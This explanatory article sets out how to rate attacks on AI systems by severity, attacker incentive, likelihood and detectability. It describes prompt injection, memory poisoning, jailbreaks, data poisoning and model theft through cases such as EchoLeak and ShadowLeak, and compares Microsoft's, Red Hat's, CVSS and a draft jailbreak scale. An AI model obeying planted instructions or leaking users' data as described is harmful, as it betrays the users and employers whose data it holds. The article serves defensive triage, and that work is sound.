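# Rating attacks on AI systems by harm, attacker incentive and likelihood

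## Attacks on AI systems and the four things a rating measures

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make it act against the wishes of its owner or user. The attacker may want it to hand over data, give help it should refuse, misread a photograph or favour one company's product. Targets include spam filters, face-recognition services and assistants built on large language models, which are programs that produce text after learning from huge amounts of it. Some of these assistants can also read a user's mail, search files and operate other software. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data.

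Companies that run AI systems receive reports of such attacks and have to decide which need fixing immediately and which can wait. They base that decision on a rating, which places very different attacks on one scale so that a reviewer can compare, for example, a leaked mailbox with a biased shopping recommendation. The reviewer first identifies the kind of attack the report describes.

### Six kinds of attack

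A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail and it gives help its developer meant it to refuse. An ordinary jailbreak may work on a single request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, points out that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data. The consequences depend on what the model can do and what it has access to.

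Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, an e-mail or a link, so that the system follows them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database. The NIST definition of prompt injection also includes users typing the overriding instructions themselves, and it calls the planted kind "indirect". The narrower meaning, planted material only, suits rating better because the two kinds of attack have different victims.

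Memory poisoning targets the notes that many assistants now keep about a user from one conversation to the next. The attacker plants an instruction or a false fact in those notes, often through prompt injection, and the assistant then treats it as the user's own preference. Because the notes persist, a single planted line can affect answers weeks later. Microsoft (2026) found businesses using memory poisoning for advertising and named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. It is one form of recommendation manipulation, which means making an AI system favour a product, source or view for the benefit of whoever is manipulating it.

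In training-data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. This requires some control over the training process, which makes it hard to do outside the laboratory, but Vassilev and colleagues list several real cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of e-mails to Google's Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. Both attacks relied on the systems continuing to learn from what the public sent them after release.

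In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have made image-recognition systems misread road signs by adding stickers, and faces by printing patterns on spectacle frames, while people noticed nothing odd. Attackers outside the laboratory use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or other people's pictures. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, where a study of 4,600 doubtful samples found 100 adversarial ones, made by simple means such as cropping and blurring. A reviewer who assumes that only clever attacks are likely will misjudge the likelihood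 of such cases.

Model theft, or model extraction, means learning a model's design or its weights (the numbers set by training) from the answers it gives. Vassilev and colleagues report that this cannot produce an exact copy, and that even a copy that behaves the same way generally takes too much computation to be practical. However, researchers have recovered some internal details of commercial language models by sending them specially crafted queries. The owner loses a trade secret, and the theft may later do more harm to other people, because an attacker who knows a model's internal details can mount stronger attacks on it.

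### Attacker, system and victim

Every attack involves somebody who attacks, a system that the attacker uses, and somebody who suffers. The three roles fall differently in each kind.

| Attack | Usual attacker | System used | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The provider's model | Third parties, such as the target of a cyberattack |
| Prompt injection | An outsider who controls a page, e-mail or file | The user's assistant | The user, or the user's employer |
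| Memory poisoning | An outsider; in the cases Microsoft found, a real business | The user's assistant and its stored notes | The user, and competitors who lose custom |
| Training-data poisoning | Anyone able to add to the training data | The developer's model | People who rely on the model, and the developer |
| Altered inputs | Often the person or program under inspection | The inspecting organisation's classifier | That organisation and whoever it protects |
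| Model theft | Someone who can send the model queries | The owner's model | The owner |

The first row differs from the next two in who is harmed and who has reason to complain. Someone who jailbreaks a model gets what they asked for and has little reason to complain, while the eventual victims may never have used the system. In prompt injection, as Vassilev and colleagues note, the user is in many cases the one harmed. The same is true of recommendation manipulation, where a user asks an honest question and receives an answer that someone else has manipulated.

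The label on a report does not always show who is the attacker and who is the victim. Planted text can contain a jailbreak, in which case the user is a victim even though the text looks like a user's attempt to misbehave. A reviewer therefore needs to find out who supplied the text.

### Four cases

Four cases serve as test pieces for the scales and arguments that follow.

- Case A: a company plants "recommend us" in the memory of people's AI assistants.
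- Case B: an e-mail makes an office assistant leak its user's files, without a click from the user.
- Case C: a universal jailbreak unlocks expert help with cyberattacks.
- Case D: a jailbreak yields text that is offensive, or that anyone could find elsewhere.

Case A comes from Microsoft's investigation. Case B is also based on a real case, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how a single crafted e-mail let an outsider with no account or password extract data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Willison, 2025) groups it with other leaks that arise whenever a system has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out.

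Cases C and D are the types of event that an outsider will find hardest to tell apart. Both involve jailbreaks, and one jailbreak could produce both, depending on what its user asks for. Microsoft's published rules for AI flaws offer a way to distinguish them. For content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, the test is whether the model gave information that is "not readily available publicly". For malicious uses more generally, it is whether the content greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources that a harmful act requires. Case C meets such a test, but the freely available text of case D does not. The same rules list offensive language as a separate concern. Microsoft grades the severity of security flaws such as data leaks, but for content problems it decides only whether they are in scope for investigation.

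### Techniques, findings and incidents

People often use "attack" for three things that a rating has to keep separate. A technique is a general method, such as memory poisoning, which has its own entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. A finding is a reported weakness in a particular system, with evidence that it can be exploited but no known harm so far. An incident is a case where someone used an attack outside testing.

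The security firm Aim Labs found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Willison wrote that the fix was in place by June. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the flaw was rated critical although there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. These facts are consistent because the rating described what the flaw allowed. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues makes a similar distinction for malware detectors. It records that researchers have fooled several commercial detectors, but that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

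Case A is the reverse. Real companies put the technique to use, so it counts as an incident, yet the harm remains largely unmeasured. Microsoft observed attempts, reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and illustrates the damage with invented examples, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned recommendation. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) belongs to a public monitor that sorts events into incidents and hazards, a division that turns on whether harm has occurred and not on whether somebody used the attack. Two careful people could thus file case A differently without disagreeing about any fact. (The OECD entry also speaks of over 50 companies, but that was Microsoft's count of prompts, and the companies numbered 31.)

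Severity is how bad the consequences are if the attack succeeds. Likelihood is the probability that someone finds the attack, uses it and succeeds. Risk combines the two. Vassilev and colleagues define it similarly, by the extent to which an event threatens a system and the severity of the outcome if it happens.

Published scales do not always separate severity from likelihood. Microsoft includes ease of exploitation in its severity table for AI flaws, and rates a leak that needs no click above one that does. The severity grade therefore already partly reflects likelihood, and a reviewer who adjusts it for likelihood counts ease of exploitation twice.

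### Why the NIST taxonomy does not rank attacks

A reviewer looking for an official list of attacks will probably find the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2 (March 2025 edition). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's objective, access and knowledge. The top-level headings are based on the attacker's technical objective, which is the property of the system the attacker is trying to break.

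An availability breakdown delays or blocks other people's use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, such as personal data, documents an assistant can read, or the model's weights. For generative systems, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

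These headings describe what went wrong in the machine, which an engineer choosing a defence wants to know, but not how much it matters. Case A fits under integrity and case B under privacy, but cases C and D both fall under misuse enablement, although one might help to shut down a hospital's computers and the other might produce a string of insults. They share a heading because Vassilev and colleagues classify the methods for defeating restrictions without specifying the misuse, explaining that the methods are much the same whatever the misuse. The other headings are just as broad. An altered road sign that sends a car the wrong way and a planted preference for one invoicing tool are both integrity violations, and privacy covers a patient's medical record as well as a company's model design.

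The same technique can appear in several categories. The index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, depending on the planted instructions. Memory poisoning has no entry of its own. An attack's name is therefore not enough to rate it, and Vassilev and colleagues do not provide ratings. They deliberately do not cover how organisations should make decisions about these attacks. They also do not recommend how much risk to accept, because the acceptable level depends heavily on the application.

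### The four questions

What the taxonomy leaves aside is the reviewer's job, and it comes down to four questions about any reported attack.

Severity is how much harm an attack would do, judged by its consequences. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises assessing an incident by, for instance, whether it led to unauthorised access or set off automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same technique can have very different consequences. Some of the planted recommendations that Microsoft found came from food and recipe sites, and others came from health and financial services, where bad advice could damage someone's health or savings.

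Attacker incentive is what the attacker expects to gain, minus the money and effort the attack takes and the expected penalty. In case A, the attacker gains business and spends almost no money or effort, because ready-made tools for planting such instructions are freely available. Microsoft found that the attempts all came from real companies, not from hackers or scammers. A reviewer who assumed the attackers were criminals would have underestimated how many people had a motive. In case D, it is hard to name anyone who gains much.

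One part of the rating is how likely attackers are to use a weakness. A serious weakness can go unused because few people could find it, because it rarely works, or because nobody with the skill has a reason to use it. Evidence of its use in real attacks helps in estimating this likelihood, but the absence of such evidence is weaker evidence, particularly for an attack that leaves few traces.

A rating measures how likely the provider, the victim or an outsider is to detect the attack, before or after the harm. In Case A, the user is unlikely to notice it. The assistant's answer looks like any other, and Microsoft expects that many users would not know how to check for tampering, even though most assistants let them view and delete stored memories. A company's security staff are more likely to notice the attack because they can search mail and messages for the links that carry the instructions.

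The answers affect one another. Early detection limits the harm. The prospect of detection raises the attacker's expected penalty, which lowers the incentive and makes the attack less likely to be used. An attack that goes undetected can also look as if nobody is using it. For example, a lack of reports of poisoned recommendations is better evidence that people rarely notice them than that they rarely happen.

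## Rating attacks that steal data or act without permission

Before grading a reported attack, a reviewer has to decide which rules apply to it. The report may describe a security flaw, which lets an attacker reach data or powers that belong to someone else, or a content problem, where the system produces text it should not. Other reports are out of scope, and the company will not investigate them. This decision can matter more than the grade, because a finding filed as a content problem may never receive one.

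Microsoft (2025) counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can exploit, when it has a security impact. The injection must send the user's data to the attacker or make the assistant do something the user did not intend. Affecting the model's output is not enough, because people add text to a model's input for that purpose. For example, an injection could make an assistant with access to e-mail send the victim's colleagues links to a fraudulent site. Those messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the victim's account.

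The reviewer also has to establish whom the attack affects. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced the company's scale for AI flaws, excludes manipulated answers that only the attacker sees, such as an insult that a user prompts a chatbot to produce. Similarly, under Microsoft's bounty rules in late 2024, injections that affected only the attacker typically earned no reward.

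Case B, the e-mail that makes an office assistant leak files, is clearly a security flaw, because it gives an outsider files that only the user should see. Cases C and D are jailbreaks, so they fall under the content rules, which test for capability gain, meaning what an attack lets someone do beyond what other available tools allow. Case A is harder to classify. Its victim is someone other than the attacker, as in case B, but the attack changes only the advice the assistant gives.

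Some reports about AI systems describe familiar flaws that don't need AI-specific rules. Microsoft treats copying a model's weights from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure, altering the stored weights as tampering, and making a model respond slowly as denial of service. The AI table covers only what these older categories miss, so a reviewer should try the older categories first.

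### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft uses four grades: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. It rates a prompt injection attack Critical if, without any user interaction, the attack extracts another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf. If the same result requires one or more clicks, the grade is Important. If the attacker can only influence or manipulate the output, Microsoft's table lists "content-related issue" instead of a grade.

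Whether an attack is rated Critical or Important often depends on whether the product around the model makes the attack need the user's help. If data leaves as soon as an answer appears on the screen, the attack needs no help, but if the data leaves through a link, the user has to click it. A confirmation step also requires the user to act. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which can draft an e-mail but leaves the user to approve and send it. By the table's logic, an injection that tried to mail out private files through such a feature would be rated Important, although the same planted text would be rated Critical if the product sent the e-mail without approval.

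The table does not make it entirely clear whether asking the assistant to summarise a page or search a mailbox counts as interaction. Many injections take effect when the user makes an ordinary request like this. The more natural reading is that such a request does not count, because Microsoft's examples of interaction are clicks and the user has not been tricked into anything.

Altered inputs, such as a doctored image that a model misreads, get the same grades as prompt injection. Microsoft counts wrong answers as this kind of flaw only if the researcher shows a clear change to a valid input that consistently produces errors and has a demonstrable effect on security.

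Microsoft rates poisoning a model during training as Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or its output goes directly to them, and as Low if only the attacker sees the results. The original announcement put the latter case out of scope. In either case, the researcher must show that the effect survives into the finished model, not just that the training data contains a suspicious record.

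The remaining rows cover attackers who work out secrets from a model's answers. The grade depends on how sensitive the information is, using four classes that Microsoft defines in its rules for online services.

| What the attacker learns | Highly confidential or confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a given record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A hidden detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
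| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Another user's input to the model | Important | Low | Low |
| The system prompt | Not in scope | Not in scope | Not in scope |

For an attack to earn any of these grades, the attacker must be able to reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy, though Microsoft gives no figure for this. The condition matters most for model theft, where usable copies are so hard to extract that few reports are likely to be rated Critical.

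The order of the rows reflects a company's priorities as well as its customers'. Theft of a confidential model ranks above extraction of another user's confidential input, although model theft mainly deprives the company of a trade secret, while extracting the input exposes a customer. Someone rating attacks on behalf of the public could reasonably reverse them. The Moderate grade for learning whether a record was in the training data is also debatable. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular illness, learning that a person's record was included would reveal the diagnosis. A reviewer could answer that the attacker has then inferred a sensitive detail of the record, which is rated Important, but the reviewer would have to read two rows together to reach that grade.

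The system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins. Researchers often get models to reveal it, and Microsoft does not count this as a vulnerability, however the prompt is classified. The rule makes sense if system prompts contain nothing worth stealing. If one contains a working password, the reviewer could still rate what the password gives access to.

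Red Hat, a software company that supplies AI models to businesses, uses the same four grades as Microsoft and defines the top two almost identically, but the lower grades differ. Red Hat gives its lowest grade to data poisoning through adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to corrupt a model, even if the model then generates wrong or malicious data. Microsoft rates poisoning as Critical if it reaches other users. Readers therefore need to know which scale a grade came from to interpret it. The difference may reflect the companies' businesses, since Microsoft runs services for many users at once and Red Hat supplies models that customers install and adapt themselves.

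Red Hat also keeps its grade unchanged if somebody later publishes a working attack, because it intends the grade to measure the flaw and not the current threat. This makes the grade closer to a strict measure of severity, although the company still reserves Critical for flaws that attackers could exploit easily.

### How CVSS produces a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. It is owned by FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, and security teams use it for all kinds of software. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* divides the metrics into three groups. Base metrics describe the flaw and assume the reasonable worst case across all the environments where the software runs. Temporal metrics adjust the score for things that change over time, such as whether attack code is available. Environmental metrics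 adjust it for one organisation's own systems and defences. The company that maintains the product usually produces the base score, so it is in effect assessing its own work.

In *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 High, and those of 9.0 or above Critical. These labels resemble Microsoft's, but they come from a formula, while Microsoft's come from a table of consequences, so a flaw can be Critical on one scale and not on the other.

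EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw behind case B, is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. GCVE (2025), a public database that reproduces the official record, lists two base scores for it, one from Microsoft and one from NVD. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft, the body authorised to issue the record, scored the flaw, and NVD assessed it independently.

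| Metric | What it describes | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can work from | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None | None |
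| Scope | Whether damage spreads beyond the part of the system with the flaw | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much secret information the attacker obtains | High | High |
| Integrity | How far the attacker can alter information | Low | None |
| Availability | How far the attacker can interrupt the service | None | None |
| Base score | | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

The first four metrics produce an exploitability figure, which is 3.9 in both assessments. The last three produce an impact figure. Each level of loss has a weight, 0.56 for high, 0.22 for low and 0 for none, and the formula combines the three weights as follows:

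Combined loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

The combined loss in NVD's assessment is 0.56. Under the formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, impact is 6.42 times the combined loss when the scope is unchanged, which gives 3.6. The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5.

Microsoft's rating of integrity loss as low raises the combined loss to about 0.66. A changed scope uses a steeper impact formula, which gives 4.7. It also multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08, so the score is 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9), or 9.3 after rounding up. Both of Microsoft's choices were needed to take the score above High. With only the scope changed it would be 8.6, and with only the integrity loss it would be 8.2.

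The published record contains no reasons for these choices, but both sides can be defended. The flaw was in Copilot and the files belonged to other parts of Microsoft's office software, so it is reasonable to say that the damage spread. It is equally reasonable to treat Copilot and the files it may read as a single system. On integrity, the attacker changed what Copilot did, but there is no sign that anyone could alter the user's documents. The two assessors agree completely about the theft of data, which is what most readers would care about, yet their scores fall in different bands.

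Microsoft's entry also contains temporal metrics: no proven attack code, an official fix and a confirmed report. Applying the specification's weights for these lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1, which is High. Anyone quoting a score therefore needs to say whether it is the base score. The same record includes EPSS and SSVC, which help in judging the likelihood of exploitation but do not change the severity score.

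### Where the labels come apart

EchoLeak is clearly Critical on Microsoft's own table. But a table and a formula can produce very different ratings for the same flaw. SearchLeak, a later flaw in the same product line, disclosed in June 2026, could have let an attacker take e-mails, calendar details and files from Copilot's enterprise search after one click on a link. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked it critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is Medium, while NVD gave it 7.5.

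The user-interaction metric strongly affects scores like these. If NVD's assessment of EchoLeak had required a click and stayed the same otherwise, the score would have been 6.5 instead of 7.5. Other combinations of metrics also produce 6.5, so this score does not show how Microsoft scored SearchLeak. Interaction also matters in Microsoft's AI table, where a one-click leak would normally be rated Important. The Next Web confirms that the critical label came from Microsoft's own severity system. Microsoft describes its table as a guideline, and ease of exploitation also counts. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address that filters were unlikely to flag, which may have made the click seem a weak obstacle.

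Version 4.0 of CVSS handles some of these difficulties better. According to the security company Sophos, it divides user interaction into none, passive and active. It also records losses in the vulnerable system separately from losses in "subsequent" systems. An assessor of EchoLeak could then state the loss in Copilot and the loss in the user's files without having to choose between changed and unchanged scope. The assessor would still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

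No version of the base score covers how visible an attack is to its victim. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. If a user had connected the feature to a Gmail account, a crafted e-mail could make it send private mail to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the data left from the service's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might show no trace of it. Two leaks of the same mailbox can get the same score even if the victim's security staff could see only one of them happening. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, with no evidence of a campaign against the public.

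### Which reports companies accept

A severity scale is useful only if a company accepts the report. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined what 264 companies tell outside researchers to report. They chose the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, to avoid businesses that merely advertise themselves as AI companies. They searched each company's website and the main bug-bounty platforms, which handle rewards for people who report flaws.

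Of the companies studied, 36% had no public channel for outsiders to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Only 8% of the companies that supply general-purpose models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those offering data science and machine learning platforms.

Among policies that mention AI, acceptance depends on the kind of flaw. Each count below includes only the policies that list that kind as in or out of scope.

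| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The study's figures of 71% acceptance for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks come from these small counts. Most AI companies never mention prompt injection, so the first figure does not mean that 71% of them accept reports of it. Still, the pattern is clear enough to be useful, with companies accepting a flaw more readily when a researcher describes it by its result, as access to data or unauthorised action, than when the researcher names a technique. It helps if reviewers, and researchers writing to them, start with what the attacker obtained.

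Google and OpenAI gave different reasons for their exclusions in the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, which run to August 2025. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may not be feasible. OpenAI excluded some AI issues because it could not fix them directly. Google had a separate channel for abuse risks, and it accepted model extraction because a model's design and weights are valuable property. It also assessed impact and probability separately.

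Only one of these arguments concerns harm. An effect confined to the user's own session does no direct damage to other users of the service, which is a fair reason to keep it off a security scale. But it may still harm people outside the service, who are the likely victims in case C. The argument that a flaw is hard to repair concerns what the company can do about it. A flaw that nobody can fix may be worse than one that is easy to fix, so a reviewer should not treat an exclusion on that ground as evidence of low severity.

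A report excluded from the ordinary bounty may still qualify for another programme. Piao and colleagues quote one that exists to find universal jailbreaks. They also counted 205 changes to AI-related rules at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025, more than half of them to scope or eligibility. Anyone deciding whether a report qualifies needs the current rules, since the previous year's may be out of date.

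Bounty rewards are only a rough guide to a flaw's severity. Of 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Companies may pay more for flaws in products they value highly and less for flaws that researchers find easily.

### Does rating by consequence work?

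In its table, Microsoft rates an attack by what it does, regardless of the method. The main advantage is that reviewers can compare different kinds of attack. A planted e-mail and a doctored image have little in common technically, but if each gives a stranger the contents of a mailbox, the victim has lost the same thing. Reviewers can also grade a leak caused by a new technique without first agreeing on what to call the technique.

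Some organisations start from the type of flaw. Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty company, rates "excessive agency", where a model has more permissions or independence than its owner intended, as P2, the second-highest of its five priorities. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, rates content manipulation High as a category. Such lists are quick to use and help reviewers start from the same rating. But a rating based only on the type of flaw would treat an assistant with too much control over a lunch menu the same as one with too much control over a payroll, although the second could do far more harm.

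Microsoft does not fully follow its own principle. If an attacker biases an assistant's answers through prompt injection, Microsoft treats this as a content issue and gives it no grade. If the attacker achieves the same bias by poisoning the training data, and the answers go to other users, Microsoft rates the flaw Critical, although the consequence for any one user could be identical. A reasonable defence is that a poisoned model may mislead everyone who uses it and is harder to repair, whereas an injection usually reaches only the people whose assistants read the planted text. That defence rests on consequences, namely the number of victims and the duration of the harm, but the table includes neither, so a planted recommendation that reached a million assistants would still have no grade.

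A more serious objection is that these ratings can miss harm outside the system. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the impact metrics in CVSS v3.1 cover only the consequences for the vulnerable component or the one the attack affects. When a person later makes a decision based on bad advice, no component loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a finance analyst who asks for a summary of what appears to be a trusted news page and receives a misleading one, because the link contains hidden instructions. Nobody has broken into the analyst's computer or taken a file. The harm occurs when the analyst acts on the summary, and Microsoft's table has no grade for it.

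Piao and colleagues compared company policies with a public database of 1,130 AI incidents and found that companies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most incidents involved content safety. The comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance, because the database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, who are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than silent data theft. Even with a generous allowance for that, security scales leave out much of what people complain about.

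Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, proposes keeping CVSS for security findings and grading harmful output on a separate scale for each customer. CVSS works well if a customer-service chatbot reveals a stranger's order details, because confidential information has leaked. If a model produces hateful language, CVSS cannot measure the harm, which would be far greater in advertising for a children's book than on an internal page. Barlow would base severity on the kind of harm, the audience, the exposure and the customer's worst case. Her employer, Intigriti, has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells bounty services that include such custom scales, but the examples are sound regardless.

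Her proposal also rates attacks by their consequences, but it counts different consequences from Microsoft's table. The objection about outside harm is therefore an argument for a longer list of harms, not for a return to rating by technique. The drawback of a longer list is that a bank and an entertainment company that each define their own worst case can no longer compare grades, and easy comparison was the main attraction of rating by consequence. For stolen data and unauthorised actions, the shorter list is usually good enough, because the loss is visible in the system and most people agree that it is a loss. For misleading or dangerous output, a reviewer who has only a security scale should record that the finding has no grade, because a grade of Low would imply that someone had assessed the harm.

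## Rating jailbreaks by what they give the attacker

Reviewers can grade very little about a jailbreak on a security scale, because any harm comes later, when the user acts on the answer. They therefore have to judge what the answer makes possible.

### Why offensive output is a poor measure

Some tests of safeguards only count bad answers. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a public ranking that the company retired in January 2025, ordered models by how many seriously harmful responses they gave to 1,000 prompts, on subjects from hate speech to illegal activities. This count helps compare how often different models' safeguards fail. It is much less useful for judging a single jailbreak, because a page of abuse counts the same as working help with a crime.

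How shocking an answer looks is also a poor guide to what it gives the attacker. A racist tirade looks worse than forty lines of dull code that may let an attacker into a company's network, but the tirade is useless to anyone planning an attack. Some of the most dangerous requests also sound respectable. A request to check a program for weaknesses reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from someone who wants to break in.

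Academic work has a related weakness, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. Many papers on jailbreaks test a technique only on sets of prompts that models normally block. These tests show whether the model answered, but not whether the answer was useful to the attacker. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a finer measure used by the bounty programme 0DIN, a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content a model produced. Content that earns a full score could still be available in any library.

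Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the best tools they already have, including other AI models. The main argument for rating jailbreaks this way is that fixing one with a large gain takes away help the attacker cannot easily replace. If a public hacking tool gives the same help, fixing the jailbreak delays the attacker by only a few minutes.

### Anthropic's draft scale

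Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July 2026, as its model Claude Fable 5 returned from a suspension that followed a reported jailbreak. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on the scale with Anthropic. The draft covers only cyberattacks and scores a jailbreak on four axes.

The first axis is capability gain. A score of 4, the highest, means that the jailbreak yields expert-quality work or greatly speeds up experts, and that misuse would have severe consequences. Help that is useful only to novices scores lower, as does unreliable help. If a model lists fifty supposed weaknesses in a program and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three. A finding that scores zero is rated CJS-0, or Informational, without being scored on the other axes.

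Breadth of capability gain is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which one technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Anthropic counts breadth because an attacker can repeat a general technique on many targets, and because a general technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that needs several. The broadest techniques are universal jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, defines these as jailbreaks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

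Ease of weaponization rates the effort and skill that an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a running attack. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces an earlier wording of this criterion, under which a jailbreak scores low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second attempt. Discoverability rates how easily an attacker can learn the technique in the first place. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

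The draft separates two kinds of expertise that reviewers could easily confuse. Capability gain concerns expertise in cyberattacks, and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak that greatly helps professional attackers but takes a prompting specialist to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (None), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were four times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be sixteen times as serious as a CJS-2 one, so averaging levels across reports would make little sense. Despite the scale's name, two of its axes describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a real problem, so a CJS level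 includes some likelihood, as Microsoft's grades do.

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise if it understates the danger but may never lower. Anthropic suggests three grounds for raising it: a single output that is alarming in itself, a weakness with no fix in prospect, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with other open findings. The ban on lowering the level protects against a company talking down the rating of its own product, but it also makes some inflated ratings hard to correct. Scoring stops only if the gain is exactly zero, so a jailbreak that offers a slight gain can still collect many points for being broad, easy and public. A reviewer who thinks the resulting level is absurd can correct it only by going back and deciding that the jailbreak offered no gain after all.

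### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record their activity. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic illustrates the scoring by imagining that someone jailbreaks a model and has it find the flaw at different dates.

In the versions set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the gain is large and the reviewer goes on to score breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The reviewer might then choose to raise the level, because Anthropic gives a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as its example of an output alarming enough to justify a higher rating, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

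In the present-day version, the model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it. The jailbreak gives the attacker nothing new, so the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Because the rating depends on what other tools can do at the time, it means little without its date and a list of the tools the reviewer compared.

A demonstration like this one can understate what a jailbreak gives an attacker. A careful researcher might demonstrate a new jailbreak on Log4Shell precisely because finding that flaw again harms nobody. Scored on that demonstration alone, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even if the same technique could make the model find flaws that no scanner detects. Scoring stops at zero gain, so the reviewer would never reach the breadth axis, which could reveal this. Before recording a zero, a reviewer should have someone try the technique, under controlled conditions,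 on a task that existing tools cannot do.

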